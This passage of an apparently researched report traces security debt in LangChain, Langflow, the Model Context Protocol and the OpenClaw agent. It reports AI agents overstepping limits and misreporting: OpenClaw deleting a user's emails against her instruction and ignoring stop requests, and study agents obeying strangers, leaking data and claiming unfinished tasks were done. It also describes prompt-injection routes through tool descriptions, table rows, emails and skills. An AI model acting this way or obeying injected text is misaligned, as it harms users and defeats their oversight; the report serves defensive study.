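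| `init_validator`: check on objects as LangChain creates them | No check on Jinja2 templates, which can run code | Jinja2 templates blocked |

According to GitHub's advisory, these changes break some uses, but programs that load only standard objects, such as messages and documents, can stay as they are. LangChain fixed the flaw and tightened the defaults in a single release, whereas Langflow tightened its login rules in stages. LangChain's task was easier because fewer programs depended on the old behavior. An application's users get the new defaults only when its developer installs the newer version, and they cannot speed that up.

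They also did not reach all of LangChain's own code. On May 8, 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026) described older parts of the library that overrode the shorter default list of approved classes and still loaded data with the broadest one. The same advisory covers a way to bypass the December fix, in the check that recognizes references to secrets. LangChain fixed both problems in versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3. The flaw scored 8.2 and affected fewer applications, because an attacker also had to send structured data that the application passed on unchecked. Applications that reduced each request to plain text were probably safe.

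### The same mistake in LangGraph and in shared prompts

LangGraph, a companion library for multi-step agents, saves an agent's progress in checkpoints so that the agent can resume later. In November 2025, GitLab's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025) reported that the default method for reading checkpoints could run an attacker's code if the attacker had gotten malicious data saved in one. Version 3.0 of the checkpoint package fixed the flaw.

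A second flaw was in LangGraph's cache. Before version 4.0.0, the cache switched to pickle by default whenever its usual format failed, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27794 Detail*. LangChain had required explicit consent for some pickle loading since early 2024, but that rule did not cover LangGraph. Caching is off unless a developer turns it on, which limited the number of applications at risk. Another 2026 advisory, listed in GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langgraph-Checkpoint package*, concerns attackers who can already alter the stored checkpoints. The maintainers classify it as "a defense-in-depth issue," meaning a weakness that matters only after another protection has failed.

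Saved prompts have caused security problems for just as long. Besides text, they can contain templates and model settings, which LangChain turns into working objects. Chase's 2023 move covered prompts stored as Python files. The December 2025 advisory covers applications that load untrusted material from the LangChain Hub, where developers share prompts, and the May 2026 advisory adds shared prompt stores in general.

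### The maintainers' case for leaving the decision to developers

LangChain's maintainers distinguish between a vulnerability in the library and a powerful feature that a developer has used unsafely. In June 2024, *Remove Python REPL from community* (Yurtsev and Friis, 2024) removed the Python tool from the package of third-party integrations. Yurtsev and Friis wrote that the tool was "not a bug in the code or an actual security risk," because it worked as intended. They removed it to satisfy companies whose security policies objected to any package containing a command for executing code.

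The project's reward program followed the same principle. In its 2024 security policy, LangChain separated vulnerabilities from "developer responsibility," paid nothing for flaws in the experimental package, and said it would mark reports of them "interesting or waste of time." Today, LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure* generally excludes gaps in best practice unless the researcher demonstrates an exploit, which could rule out reports of unsafe defaults that nobody has yet shown to be exploitable.

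A good argument for the opt-in flags is that the need for protection depends on the setting. A table agent that runs Python adds little risk on an analyst's own laptop, but behind a public website it could let a stranger take over the server. LangChain cannot reliably tell these situations apart, and it cannot easily provide the protection itself. As the 2023 security notice explains, isolation has to happen outside the Python process in which LangChain runs, so whoever operates the application has to set it up. LangChain's *Security policy* advises developers to give a model only the permissions it needs, such as read-only database access, and to assume that it may use those permissions in any way they allow.

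The argument is much weaker for the flaws in saving and loading. Mistaking user data for a trusted object is wrong in every context, and few applications needed LangChain to read secrets from the environment without being told to. Not knowing the context is also a reason to choose the cautious default, since a developer who knows the context is safe can loosen that default. The maintainers accepted this for code execution when they made `allow_dangerous_code` false by default.

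LangChain's maintainers have been less consistent about security after a developer opts in. The agents behind the opt-in flag are in the experimental package, which LangChain's page on the Python tool warns "is no longer maintained." Developers who still depend on it can't count on the project to fix new flaws.

### How Langflow opted in for its users

Leaving the decision to the developer works best when the developer knows who will use the application and on what data. Langflow's developers did not know this, because Langflow is a general tool whose users build applications that the developers never see.

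Langflow's CSV Agent uses LangChain's agent to answer users' questions about a table. Langflow's developers hardcoded `allow_dangerous_code=True` in the component, so an attacker could use prompt injection to run commands on the server, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27966 Detail* (February 2026). OSV's *GHSA-3645-fxcv-hqr4* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 9.8 and adds that there was no switch in the component or environment setting in Langflow to turn the behavior off.

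The attacker may not have needed to write to the agent directly. LangChain's table agent puts the first five rows of the table into the model's prompt by default, according to its reference page. If Langflow kept that setting, a table from an untrusted source could have contained instructions for the model. Langflow's automatic login was also still on by default, so strangers may have been able to use the agent themselves on many servers.

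LangChain's flag required Langflow's developers to type the word "dangerous" to make the component work. But the warning did not reach the users who placed the component on their canvas or the operators whose servers it could expose. They were given no choice about the setting and had no reason to think there was one, so the flag did not protect them. The setting was visible in Langflow's public source code, but it stayed there until a researcher reported it.

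The advisory recommends either letting Langflow's users choose through an interface switch that is off by default, or removing the Python tool from the component. Either change would have kept LangChain's protection in place for people who never open the settings. The only evidence of harm is a researcher's demonstration, and VulnCheck's list of exploited Langflow flaws did not include this one as of August 11, 2026. Version 1.8.0 fixed the flaw. Operators of older versions have no setting to change, so they have to upgrade or stop using the component.

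## The Model Context Protocol: authorization added after release

LangChain's maintainers can change a default by releasing a new version of their library. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have less control, because MCP is a written standard that other developers build into their own programs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published it in November 2024 to give agents a common way to call tools. By July 2026, monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to implement the protocol, had passed 400 million, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

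A program such as a coding assistant contains an MCP client, which connects to one or more MCP servers. Each server offers tools, for example to search a database or create a calendar entry. The client fetches a list of the tools with plain-language descriptions, which it gives to the model. It then sends the model's calls to the server and brings back the results. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) points out that models treat text from servers as trusted, so a malicious server can use that text for prompt injection.

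Some servers are local. The client starts them as programs on the user's computer and exchanges messages with them through a connection called stdio. Other servers are remote, and the client reaches them over a network with ordinary web requests.

### November 2024: no common login

The protocol's first version left out authentication, which establishes who is connecting, and authorization, which determines what they may do. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024) states that both were "not currently part of the core MCP specification" and that the maintainers were considering ways to add them.

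The lack of authorization was reasonable for local servers, because they run under the user's own account and other machines can't connect to them. Most early use was local. AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2* describes early users downloading servers and running them on their own machines.

But the same version also defined a network connection. For that connection, Model Context Protocol (2024) required servers to check which website a request came from and recommended "proper authentication for all connections," but it didn't specify a method. Developers could invent their own, which works well when one company writes both the client and the server. A general-purpose client can't know an unfamiliar server's private login scheme, so developers who wanted every client to be able to connect had a reason to leave authentication out. The omission is security debt, even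 though it hardly affected local users, because the maintainers had foreseen the need for authentication and postponed a common solution.

### March 2025: a shared login method

The revision of March 26, 2025 gave network servers a common method, using OAuth 2.1. OAuth is a standard that lets a person allow one program to use their account on another service without giving it the password. In Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), the login has four steps:

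1. The client contacts the server without credentials, and the server refuses the request and asks for a login.
2. The client opens a login page in the user's browser, where the user logs in and approves the access.
3. The browser passes a one-time code back to the client.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token, which it sends with every later request.

Clients must also create a secret before the second step and prove in the fourth that they hold it, so a thief who intercepts only the code can't use it.

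Authorization is optional for MCP servers, but developers who add it must follow OAuth 2.1 and encrypt the connection to the login page. Network servers with authorization should follow MCP's authorization framework, and local servers should not, since they can take credentials from the environment of the computer they run on. Developers may depart from either recommendation if they have a good reason. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls OAuth 2.1 mandatory from this revision on, but this is true only of servers that offer authorization.

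Under OAuth, a client program is normally registered with a login service in advance. But an MCP client may first connect to a server when its user pastes in an address. The maintainers therefore recommended dynamic client registration, which lets an unknown client register itself automatically.

### June 2025: tokens for one server only

The March rules didn't require a client to specify which server a token was for. A user might connect one client to a dozen servers from different developers, and a malicious server that obtained a token could try it on another. The June 18 revision required clients to name the intended server when asking for the user's approval and when exchanging the authorization code for a token. The maintainers wrote in the changelog that this was "to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens."

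Servers had to reject any token issued for a different service. The new text, Model Context Protocol (2025), also forbade them to forward a user's token to another service, a practice called token passthrough. Passthrough was a risk because the receiving service might assume that the MCP server had checked the token, or treat the request as the server's own. An MCP server that needs a user's data from another service now has to obtain a separate token for that service.

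The June revision also made the MCP server an OAuth resource server, which checks tokens, and left issuing them to an authorization server. The same developer can still run both, but a company can also connect its MCP servers to a login service it already operates. Each protected MCP server must publish the location of its authorization server so that clients can find it.

Authorization remained optional, and the token rule gives full protection only if the authorization server supports it. The login company WorkOS (2026) wrote in September 2026 that developers still widely omitted both naming the intended server and the check on the receiving side, 15 months after these steps became mandatory.

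### Two flaws in early tools

In the summer of 2025, security researchers found serious flaws in two tools that many MCP developers used. One was MCP Inspector, the project's own program for testing servers. Its web page connects to a background process on the developer's computer, which can start local servers. Before version 0.14.1, that process required no login, so a malicious website could reach it through the developer's browser and run code on the computer. The flaw, CVE-2025-49596, has a CVSS score of 9.4. The fix added a secret token for each session and a check on where requests come from.

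The maintainers had warned server developers in the protocol's first version that websites could reach local servers, but their own testing tool had no protection against this. The flaw also weakens the case for omitting a login on a local machine, since the attack came through the owner's browser, as with Langflow's cross-site flaw.

The other tool, mcp-remote, connects clients that support only local servers to remote ones and handles the login for them. Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 passed a login address supplied by the server to the operating system without checking it properly, so a malicious server could run commands on the computer of anyone who connected to it. The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, scored 9.6 and was fixed in version 0.1.16. The vulnerable code was part of the login process, so adding authorization exposed users of this tool to a new attack. The security companies Oligo Security,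 which found the Inspector flaw, and JFrog, which found the mcp-remote flaw, demonstrated them but reported no victims.

### November 2025: identifying clients and asking before running servers

Dynamic registration let clients describe themselves, and a login service couldn't easily verify the description. According to the maintainers' security guidance, Model Context Protocol (2025), this creates a risk for servers that pass users on to another company's service. In some configurations, a malicious client could register itself and benefit from an approval the user had given earlier for something else.

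Zhou and colleagues later measured how common such problems were by testing the logins of 119 remote servers that supported dynamic registration. They found 325 flaws, with at least one on every server. Flaws in dynamic registration affected 96.6% of the servers. The researchers could not test another 316 servers because of strict company access controls, and those may be better protected.

The revision of November 25, 2025 introduced Client ID Metadata Documents as the recommended alternative to dynamic registration. A client's developer publishes a document at a web address the developer controls, and that address identifies the client. The login service fetches the document and checks that it lists the destination the client requested for the authorization code. In the words of the proposal for the change, "trust flows from the client's domain." The revision also changed dynamic registration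 from "should" to "may" and kept it as a fallback.

Under the new method, a malicious program on the user's computer can still easily imitate a client that runs there. The program can refer to a well-known client's document, and the approval page then shows that client's name. The November edition of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) therefore requires login services to show where the authorization code will be sent and recommends an extra warning for local addresses.

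Servers also gained a standard way to request more permissions when a task needs them, so a client doesn't have to ask for every permission at the start. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) describes another addition, Cross App Access, which lets an organization decide which connections its employees' programs may make.

Another change covered local servers, to which the login rules don't apply. Some clients let users install a server by clicking a link that contains the command for starting it. In *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, Delimarsky (2025) warned that an attacker could use such a link to run arbitrary commands, and that the specification had no explicit requirements to prevent this. The project adopted his proposal, which requires a client to show the command and get the user's explicit consent before running it.

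This rule stops a link from running something silently, but users must judge a line of code that many can't read. It also doesn't contain the server once the user has agreed. The rule is easy to miss because the November changelog, Model Context Protocol (2025), doesn't mention it, only an update to the security guidance.

### July 2026: checking which service issued a login

A client that uses many login services can confuse one with another. Duende Software (2026), a company that makes login software, describes how an attacker who controls one of the services can exploit this in a mix-up attack, in which the client may send the attacker a code that came from an honest service. The MCP maintainers wrote in their release candidate announcement that this kind of attack is more prevalent in MCP because a single client typically connects to many servers (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

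The revision of July 28, 2026 requires clients to record which login service they contacted and to reject any response that names a different sender. Login services should include their name in the response but don't have to. If a service neither includes its name nor has announced that it will, the client continues without this check. The current edition of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) says the maintainers expect to require the name in a future revision.

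Clients must also store the credentials they receive from each login service separately and never use them with another service. The maintainers formally deprecated dynamic registration, so new software should not adopt it, but existing software can still use it. Authorization as a whole is optional in this revision, as it was in March 2025.

The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, presents these changes as a way to make the relationships between clients, servers and login services explicit. Each revision from March 2025 on made logins safer for developers who had chosen to include them, but the changes don't help a user who connects to a server with no login.

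### Why old versions stay in use

When Langflow turned login on by default, the change took effect in the next copy anyone installed. A revision of MCP protects a user only after the SDK maintainers implement it, the developers of each client and server adopt the new SDK, and the people who run those programs install the update. Nobody can push the change to all of them, and the maintainers don't have a list of everyone who runs a server.

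Older software also keeps working because clients and servers indicate to each other which versions they support, and many support several. In its release notes for the July candidate, reproduced in *MCP*, the project warned that the previous version might remain in use for an "undetermined amount of time." In January 2026, two months after the November revision, Stack Overflow (2026) still described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented.

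Rules that both clients and services must implement are the hardest to tighten. If clients rejected every login response that lacked the sender's name, their users would lose access to services that hadn't been updated. Clients accept such responses, so checking the name protects users only where the honest service already includes it. Even with this leniency, some clients will refuse valid logins until their developers pass the sender's name to the SDK, according to the Model Context Protocol proposal behind the rule.

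The maintainers have chosen to make such changes slowly and predictably. Under a policy adopted in July 2026, at least twelve months must pass between the deprecation of a feature and its removal. The March 2025 revision replaced the original network connection, according to that version's list of changes from the Model Context Protocol project, but the connection was still part of the specification sixteen months later. The list of July 2026 changes, Model Context Protocol (2026), only reclassified it as deprecated under the new policy. Companies that build on the protocol need this stability, and the July revision had already broken existing programs by removing sessions, which let servers recognize successive requests from the same client. But the twelve-month minimum applies to features with weak security as well as to harmless ones.

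The maintainers have some influence through the SDKs. They expected the most fully supported SDKs to implement the July revision within the ten weeks between the release candidate and the final text. They also now require a matching test before a proposed change to the standard can become final. The developers of the largest clients could go further and block connections to servers that omit mandatory protections. Their users would lose some tools, while users of other clients could still connect to those servers.

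Developers also repeat one another's mistakes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin found the same flaw in servers written by Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, a French government agency and an Indonesian city. An outsider could use any of these servers to send requests to other systems. Each organization had to fix its own server, and those fixes did not protect other servers with the same mistake.

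### How many public servers have no login

Several researchers have tried to count open servers, using different methods. Zhou and colleagues found 28,715 candidates through FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. They sent each candidate the protocol's opening message and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid response. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found only one that was not an MCP server.

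Padilla drew on eleven sources in July 2026, including code repositories, server directories and website certificate records. He confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them. The newest figure comes from *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026), a security engineer's December 2 blog post that uses data from AllMCPs, a server directory.

| Scan | Servers in the result | What the scan found |
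|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | 7,973 | 40.55% had no authentication |
| Padilla, July 2026 | 414 | 91.8% had no OAuth login |
| Aleinikov, December 2026 | 8,774 | 53% had no authentication |

The 91.8% is not comparable with the other two figures, because a server without OAuth may still require a key. In the May scan, 29% of all servers used a fixed token or key, and another 30.45% used OAuth. One study searched the internet and the other used a directory, so the rise from 40.55% to 53% doesn't show that security got worse. Together, these two figures suggest that roughly half of the remote servers researchers can find have no login.

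The counts also don't separate out duplicate or short-lived servers. Of the 1,118 servers in the May scan that supported dynamic registration, 387 were redundant, such as several copies of one service. If open servers include a similar share of duplicates, the totals overstate the number of independent ones. Padilla found that 41.6% of the servers in one of his scans had disappeared three days later.

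Some servers don't need a login, such as one that searches public documentation. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, which its operators had exposed by mistake. Anyone who connected could look up names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses in more than 5,000 records. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-61510. Because the researchers examined only a sample, they can't say how many of the 3,233 open servers are similar cases.

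Open servers are more worrying when their tools can change things. Among the tools on the confirmed servers, Padilla counted 687 that could run system commands and had no access controls. He also found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting on the 414 servers he tested. According to the same paper, the internet-scanning company Censys had counted more than 21,000 publicly accessible MCP endpoints by May 2026, so the scans may have missed a large share of them.

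Automated ratings of the servers are less reliable than these counts. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, cites a July 2026 study in which existing security scanners labeled 96.89% of 64,611 servers as risky. The researchers concluded that the warnings were unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. Such scores depend largely on what the scanner's developer counts as a risk, whereas a researcher can observe a missing login by connecting to the server.

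Clients can also be exposed to abandoned servers. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in September that the security company OX Security had examined more than 15,000 servers in public listings. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026) puts the number at 15,465 and adds that some used expired domain names. A stranger who registered such a name could answer requests from clients that still trust it. OX Security found that no marketplace had vetted these servers, a problem that also affects agent skills.

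### The dispute over starting local servers

To start a local server, an MCP client runs a command from its settings, so an outsider who can change those settings can choose the command. Anthropic and OX Security disagree about whether this design is itself a flaw. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, OX Security's research led to more than ten CVEs rated high or critical, in products including Langflow, the model gateway LiteLLM and the code editor Windsurf.

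OX Security wanted a change in the protocol. By its account, Anthropic declined, described the way local servers start as a secure default, and held developers responsible for checking what goes into the command. OX Security objected to relying on 200,000 developers to make those checks correctly. Anthropic's only word on the record was "expected," and it did not respond to VentureBeat's request for comment. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, told Infosecurity Magazine that the research exposed "a shocking gap in the security of foundational AI infrastructure."

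Anthropic's position follows from the design. A client has to start a program to use a local server, and the first version of the protocol described this. The protocol assumes that the user, or someone the user trusts, wrote the settings. This is usually true on a personal computer. On a shared web platform, the settings may come from another customer or a stranger, and the same feature then allows remote code execution. There, the platform's developers have broken the protocol's assumption.

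OX Security's argument is stronger as a criticism of the design than as a claim that the protocol contains a conventional bug. More than ten products made the same mistake, so the assumption is evidently easy to overlook. The maintainers could add a safeguard to the SDKs, such as a list of permitted commands or a setting like LangChain's `allow_dangerous_code`. This would reach many products without every developer having to discover the problem. It would also break some legitimate servers, and developers in a hurry could switch it off, as Langflow's did with LangChain's setting.

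The consent rule from November 2025 protects people who click an installation link on their own computer. But on a web platform, the person approving the command may be the attacker, and the owner of the server that runs it may never see the request.

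## OpenClaw: a single-user design adopted by companies

OpenClaw is an assistant that people run on their own computers and direct through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Its developers assumed each copy would have one owner, who would trust it with everything on the machine. Companies then set it up for whole teams. The developers responded with many fixes and, in August 2026, multi-user features, but they kept the original assumption.

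### From a WhatsApp tool to version 2.0

Willison (2026) traced the project's names through the history of its description file. The project began on November 24, 2025 as Warelay, a program for sending WhatsApp messages and answering them automatically. In December it became Clawdis, and its description changed to "Personal AI Assistant." The name Clawdbot first appeared in the file on January 4, 2026, although some accounts, including 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, use that name for the first release in November. Peter Steinberger, the software engineer who founded the project, renamed it Moltbot on January 27 at Anthropic's request, and it became OpenClaw three days later.

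By February 15, some 600 contributors had made 10,000 commits. That day, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and planned to transfer the project to an independent foundation. In OpenClaw's post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* (2026), he wrote that companies were running the software in production and helping to secure it. Its design also affects other products. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that developers of proprietary agents often borrow ideas or copy code from influential open-source projects like OpenClaw.

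According to the version 2.0 announcement, OpenClaw had 106 releases in 230 days, most of them within a day or two of the previous one. The maintainers then released nothing for nearly seven weeks while they prepared version 2.0, which came out in August 2026. It combined more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 933 contributors, about half of all the pull requests the project had ever merged. Any security fix merged during those weeks would normally not have reached users until version 2.0 came out.

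### How a message becomes a command

A program called the gateway runs continuously on the owner's computer and connects the other parts. Each messaging platform, which OpenClaw calls a channel, has its own adapter. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 15 of them, including adapters for Telegram, Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams. A message passes through these stages:

1. The channel's adapter checks whether the sender is on the owner's list of permitted people and identifies the conversation that the message belongs to.
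2. The gateway places the message in a queue and starts the agent.
3. The agent adds the conversation history and other context, then sends everything to a language model.
4. If the model calls a tool, the agent handles simple tasks such as reading a file itself. It sends shell commands through the gateway to a separate program that runs them.
5. That program compares the command with a list of approved commands and checks whether the owner has to confirm it. It then runs the command inside a Docker container, which serves as the sandbox, or directly on the computer.

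The reply returns to the user through the same channel. An owner can also pair a second device, such as a Mac, with the gateway and let the agent run commands on it.

The gateway has a control panel, a web page where the owner chats with the agent and changes its settings. Anyone who controls the gateway can read the conversations, change the rules for commands and then run commands. In January 2026, researchers found two flaws that gave outsiders this control.

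### Local traffic counted as trusted

At first the gateway required a login only if the owner had set one up. Without one, any program on the same computer could connect and change the configuration, according to the January 12 edition of OpenClaw's *Security* (2026). By then the setup wizard created a token by default, but owners who had installed OpenClaw earlier or skipped the wizard had no login until they added one. They could use a repair command to generate the token.

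The maintainers assumed that only the owner's programs could connect from the same computer. But some owners put the gateway behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives web traffic and forwards it to another program. If the proxy ran on the same machine, every request from the internet seemed to come from that machine, so the gateway trusted strangers as if they were local programs.

Tenable's *Agentic AI security how to mitigate Clawdbot Moltbot OpenClaw vulnerabilities* lists this proxy flaw among the project's early problems. Constantinescu (2026) reported on January 27 in *Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks* that investigators had found hundreds of control panels on the public internet. The proxy flaw may not explain all of them, since Tenable also describes users who had left the panel open without a password.

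The maintainers fixed this in late January with Clawdbot's *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy*. Proxies usually attach the visitor's original address to each request. If the gateway receives such an address from a proxy that the owner hasn't listed as trusted, it no longer treats the connection as local. If the owner hasn't set up a login either, it rejects the connection. Existing installations got this protection as soon as their owners updated, and some owners presumably lost remote access until they changed their settings. Langflow's developers postponed a similar disruption until version 1.13.

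Other parts of OpenClaw relied on the same assumption. NVD's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) describes it in the optional plugin for BlueBubbles, which connects the agent to Apple's iMessage. When OpenClaw ran behind a proxy, an outsider could bypass the password that the owner had set for the plugin. The maintainers fixed this in version 2026.2.12. Suwansathit and colleagues found a related exception in the code for Twilio, a telephone and messaging service. The exception was optional, and the documentation called it "less secure."

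### A link that gave away the gateway

CVE-2026-25253 affected owners who had never exposed their gateway to the internet. The control panel could take the gateway's address from the link that opened it, and it immediately connected to that address and sent the owner's token there without checking it. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), an attacker who obtained the token could change the sandbox and tool settings and run commands on the owner's computer. Accepting only local connections gave no protection, because the owner's own browser made the outgoing connection. The cross-site flaws in Langflow and MCP Inspector also relied on the user's browser to make the connection.

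INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw with a severity score of 8.8 in its entry *CVE-2026-25253*. The maintainers fixed it in version 2026.1.29, a few days before the details became public. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* reported demonstrations by researchers but no confirmed widespread exploitation. The university's security office issued the notice about ten weeks after the program's first commit, which suggests that people had already brought it onto institutional computers.

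### What 470 advisories had in common

Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University collected the 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026. They sorted the advisories by which component contained the flaw and how an attacker could use it. For representative flaws, they compared the code before and after the fix to find the cause.

A coordinated audit produced 73 advisories by February 16. Another 150 followed before the end of the month, while the maintainers were still merging the first fixes, and 247 more came between March and mid-April.

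| Component | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging channels | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy (the rules for running commands) | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool handling, including files and browser | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text that the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. Each group's share of the advisories partly reflects where researchers looked. In a February snapshot of 190 advisories, command policy was the largest group at 24.2%. Advisories about it then rose from 46 to 77, but those about the gateway and the channels roughly tripled.

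The channels are the clearest example of what the researchers call scattered checks. In 13 advisories, an adapter compared the sender's display name or username with the owner's list of permitted people. Users can change these names, so a stranger could pass as someone the owner trusted. The platforms also give each account a permanent identifier, but developers repeatedly chose the readable name across adapters. The developers of the Telegram code treated username matching as a feature and had an automated test to confirm that it worked.

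The maintainers reversed that test when they switched Telegram to permanent identifiers. Existing users' lists of permitted people would have stopped working, so the maintainers added a repair command that looks up the identifier for each username on an owner's list. According to OpenClaw's security documentation from May 2026, owners could still turn name matching back on for several other channels, including Discord and Slack, through a setting whose name begins with "dangerously."

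Between February 22 and 24, the maintainers separately repaired three flaws in the command policy. All three arose because the filter judged a command by its text, which the operating system could interpret differently. One repair required a new module because the original code could not handle the kind of program involved.

The sandbox code passed the container's settings to Docker without checking them. Unsafe settings could give code in the container access to the host machine. The fix added 691 lines and removed 6. The researchers concluded that isolation had until then depended on Docker's defaults.

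An attacker could also combine flaws in different components. Two parts of OpenClaw accepted a gateway address without checking it, so the login token could be sent to a stranger's server. A third part let anyone with that token rewrite the list of approved commands. Each flaw had an advisory rating of moderate or high, but together they let an outsider run commands on the host. No single part of the program checked the whole request, from the model's tool call to the command.

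The researchers recommend such a point, which would check who is asking for a command and whether that person may run it. They argue that using one shared function to identify senders across the channels would have prevented all 13 bypasses. This is plausible because the flaws had the same cause and the platforms already supplied the safer identifier. A mistake in a shared function would affect every channel, but the maintainers would only need to correct it once. But the detailed analysis of channels covers only 35 of the 119 advisories, so the later advisories may have other causes.

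The security company CertiK reached a similar diagnosis in its *OpenClaw Security Report* (2026), which uses data up to March 18. The report counts more than 60 ways to bypass the lists of permitted senders and attributes many file-access flaws to modules that each had their own checks. CertiK and the Texas A&M researchers studied many of the same published flaws, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had studied different ones.

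In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) studied 162 Reddit posts about concrete security concerns, selected from more than 25,000, and 180 issues from OpenClaw's GitHub page. They also concluded that the problems were recurring failures to separate trusted from untrusted parts of the system. They didn't test whether anyone could exploit the reported weaknesses, and people who post about security on Reddit are not typical OpenClaw users.

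### One trusted person per gateway

OpenClaw's maintainers judge such reports against a written trust model. In the May 2026 version, each gateway serves one trusted operator or a group whose members trust each other. Anyone who can edit the gateway's files counts as a trusted operator. Anyone allowed to message an agent shares its access to tools. Separate conversations help keep people's messages private from each other, but they don't limit what each person can make the agent do. People who don't trust each other need separate gateways with separate credentials, and preferably separate computers.

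Within this boundary, the agent runs commands on the owner's computer without asking for approval unless the owner changes the setting. The maintainers describe this default as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself." The sandbox is also off by default. The maintainers usually close reports of prompt injection unless the attack also gets past a login, a policy or a sandbox.

This rule helps the maintainers sort reports, more than half of which they have closed as invalid, but it leaves out much of the danger to an ordinary owner. If the agent runs commands without approval or a sandbox, an instruction hidden in an email can lead it to do serious damage without any flaw that the project would count as a vulnerability.

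OpenClaw can also harm its owner when no attacker is involved. Willison quotes Summer Yue, who had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. Her inbox was so large that the agent had to condense the conversation to make room, and it dropped her instruction to wait. It began deleting emails in bulk and kept going while she told it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. An approval rule enforced by the program rather than the model would still have applied after the agent condensed the conversation.

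Skills also fall inside the trusted boundary. The agent loads their text as if the owner had written it, which made malicious skills on ClawHub especially dangerous.

The network defaults are stricter on an ordinary computer, where the gateway accepts only local connections. In the ready-made container images, it accepts connections from the network, according to the October 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Security*. This is probably because nothing outside a container can reach a program that listens only inside it. But people often use these images on rented servers, where a gateway without a login may be open to anyone. The maintainers tell operators to require a login when using this default.

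Owners can run an audit command that warns about risky settings. Its automatic repair restricts open group chats to approved senders, hides sensitive data in logs and tightens file permissions, but it doesn't turn on the sandbox or approval prompts. The maintainers also publish a stricter configuration that owners can copy in about a minute. It keeps the gateway local, requires a token, and blocks commands and file access. Owners who use it have to selectively restore command and file access before the agent can do much more than exchange messages.

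### How the security page changed

The January 12 edition, a single informal page, opens with a warning that running an agent with shell access is "spicy." By October the maintainers had replaced it with a set of guides, including a checklist for exposing a gateway and instructions for responding to an intrusion. The later column of this table draws on the May and October 2026 documentation and, for the sandbox, on The Register's August report.

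| Subject | January 12, 2026 | May to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Owner fully, approved friends partly, strangers not at all | One trust boundary per gateway |
| Access to the gateway | Login only if set; wizard creates a token | Devices connecting over the network must also pair |
| Messages from unknown people | Pairing code that the owner must approve | The same on most channels; a few trust all workspace members |
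| Group chats | Requiring a mention listed as a hardening step | Approved groups only, usually with a mention required |
| Commands | Sandbox recommended for sensitive tools | No approval prompts; sandbox off by default |

The most important change is in the trust model, which the maintainers narrowed as more organizations adopted the software. In January they gave approved friends "limited trust" and offered sample settings for a family or work agent with a sandbox and read-only tools, and for a public agent without file or shell access. A reader could reasonably have concluded that one gateway could safely serve people with different levels of trust. The maintainers still provide settings for individual agents, but by May they warned that a shared gateway does not protect people from one another.

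They saw the risk of shared chats early. According to the January page, on the first day a friendly tester asked the agent for a list of the files in the owner's home folder, and the agent posted it to a group chat. The missing protections between users were therefore foreseeable security debt, even if a single owner had little need for them.

In October the maintainers wrote that OpenClaw "ships with conservative defaults." This is largely true of the defaults that control who can reach the agent. Unknown senders already needed approval in January, and the controls on groups and network connections have become stricter since. The defaults that control what the agent can do once someone has reached it are much less conservative.

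### Did *Agents of Chaos* test realistic settings?

In *Agents of Chaos*, the best-known study of a shared OpenClaw setup, Shapira et al. (February 2026) put six agents on a live Discord server and gave them email accounts, file storage and unrestricted shell access. They told the agents to help any researcher who asked. For two weeks, twenty researchers made ordinary requests or looked for weaknesses.

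The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners. One agent gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher. When a non-owner asked the same agent to delete a message containing a secret, it disabled its own email program, but the message remained in the online mailbox. Another agent refused to reveal a planted Social Security number but disclosed it as part of a full email. In several cases, agents reported finishing tasks they had not completed. The researchers also recorded six safe behaviors, such as refusing to hand over configuration files.

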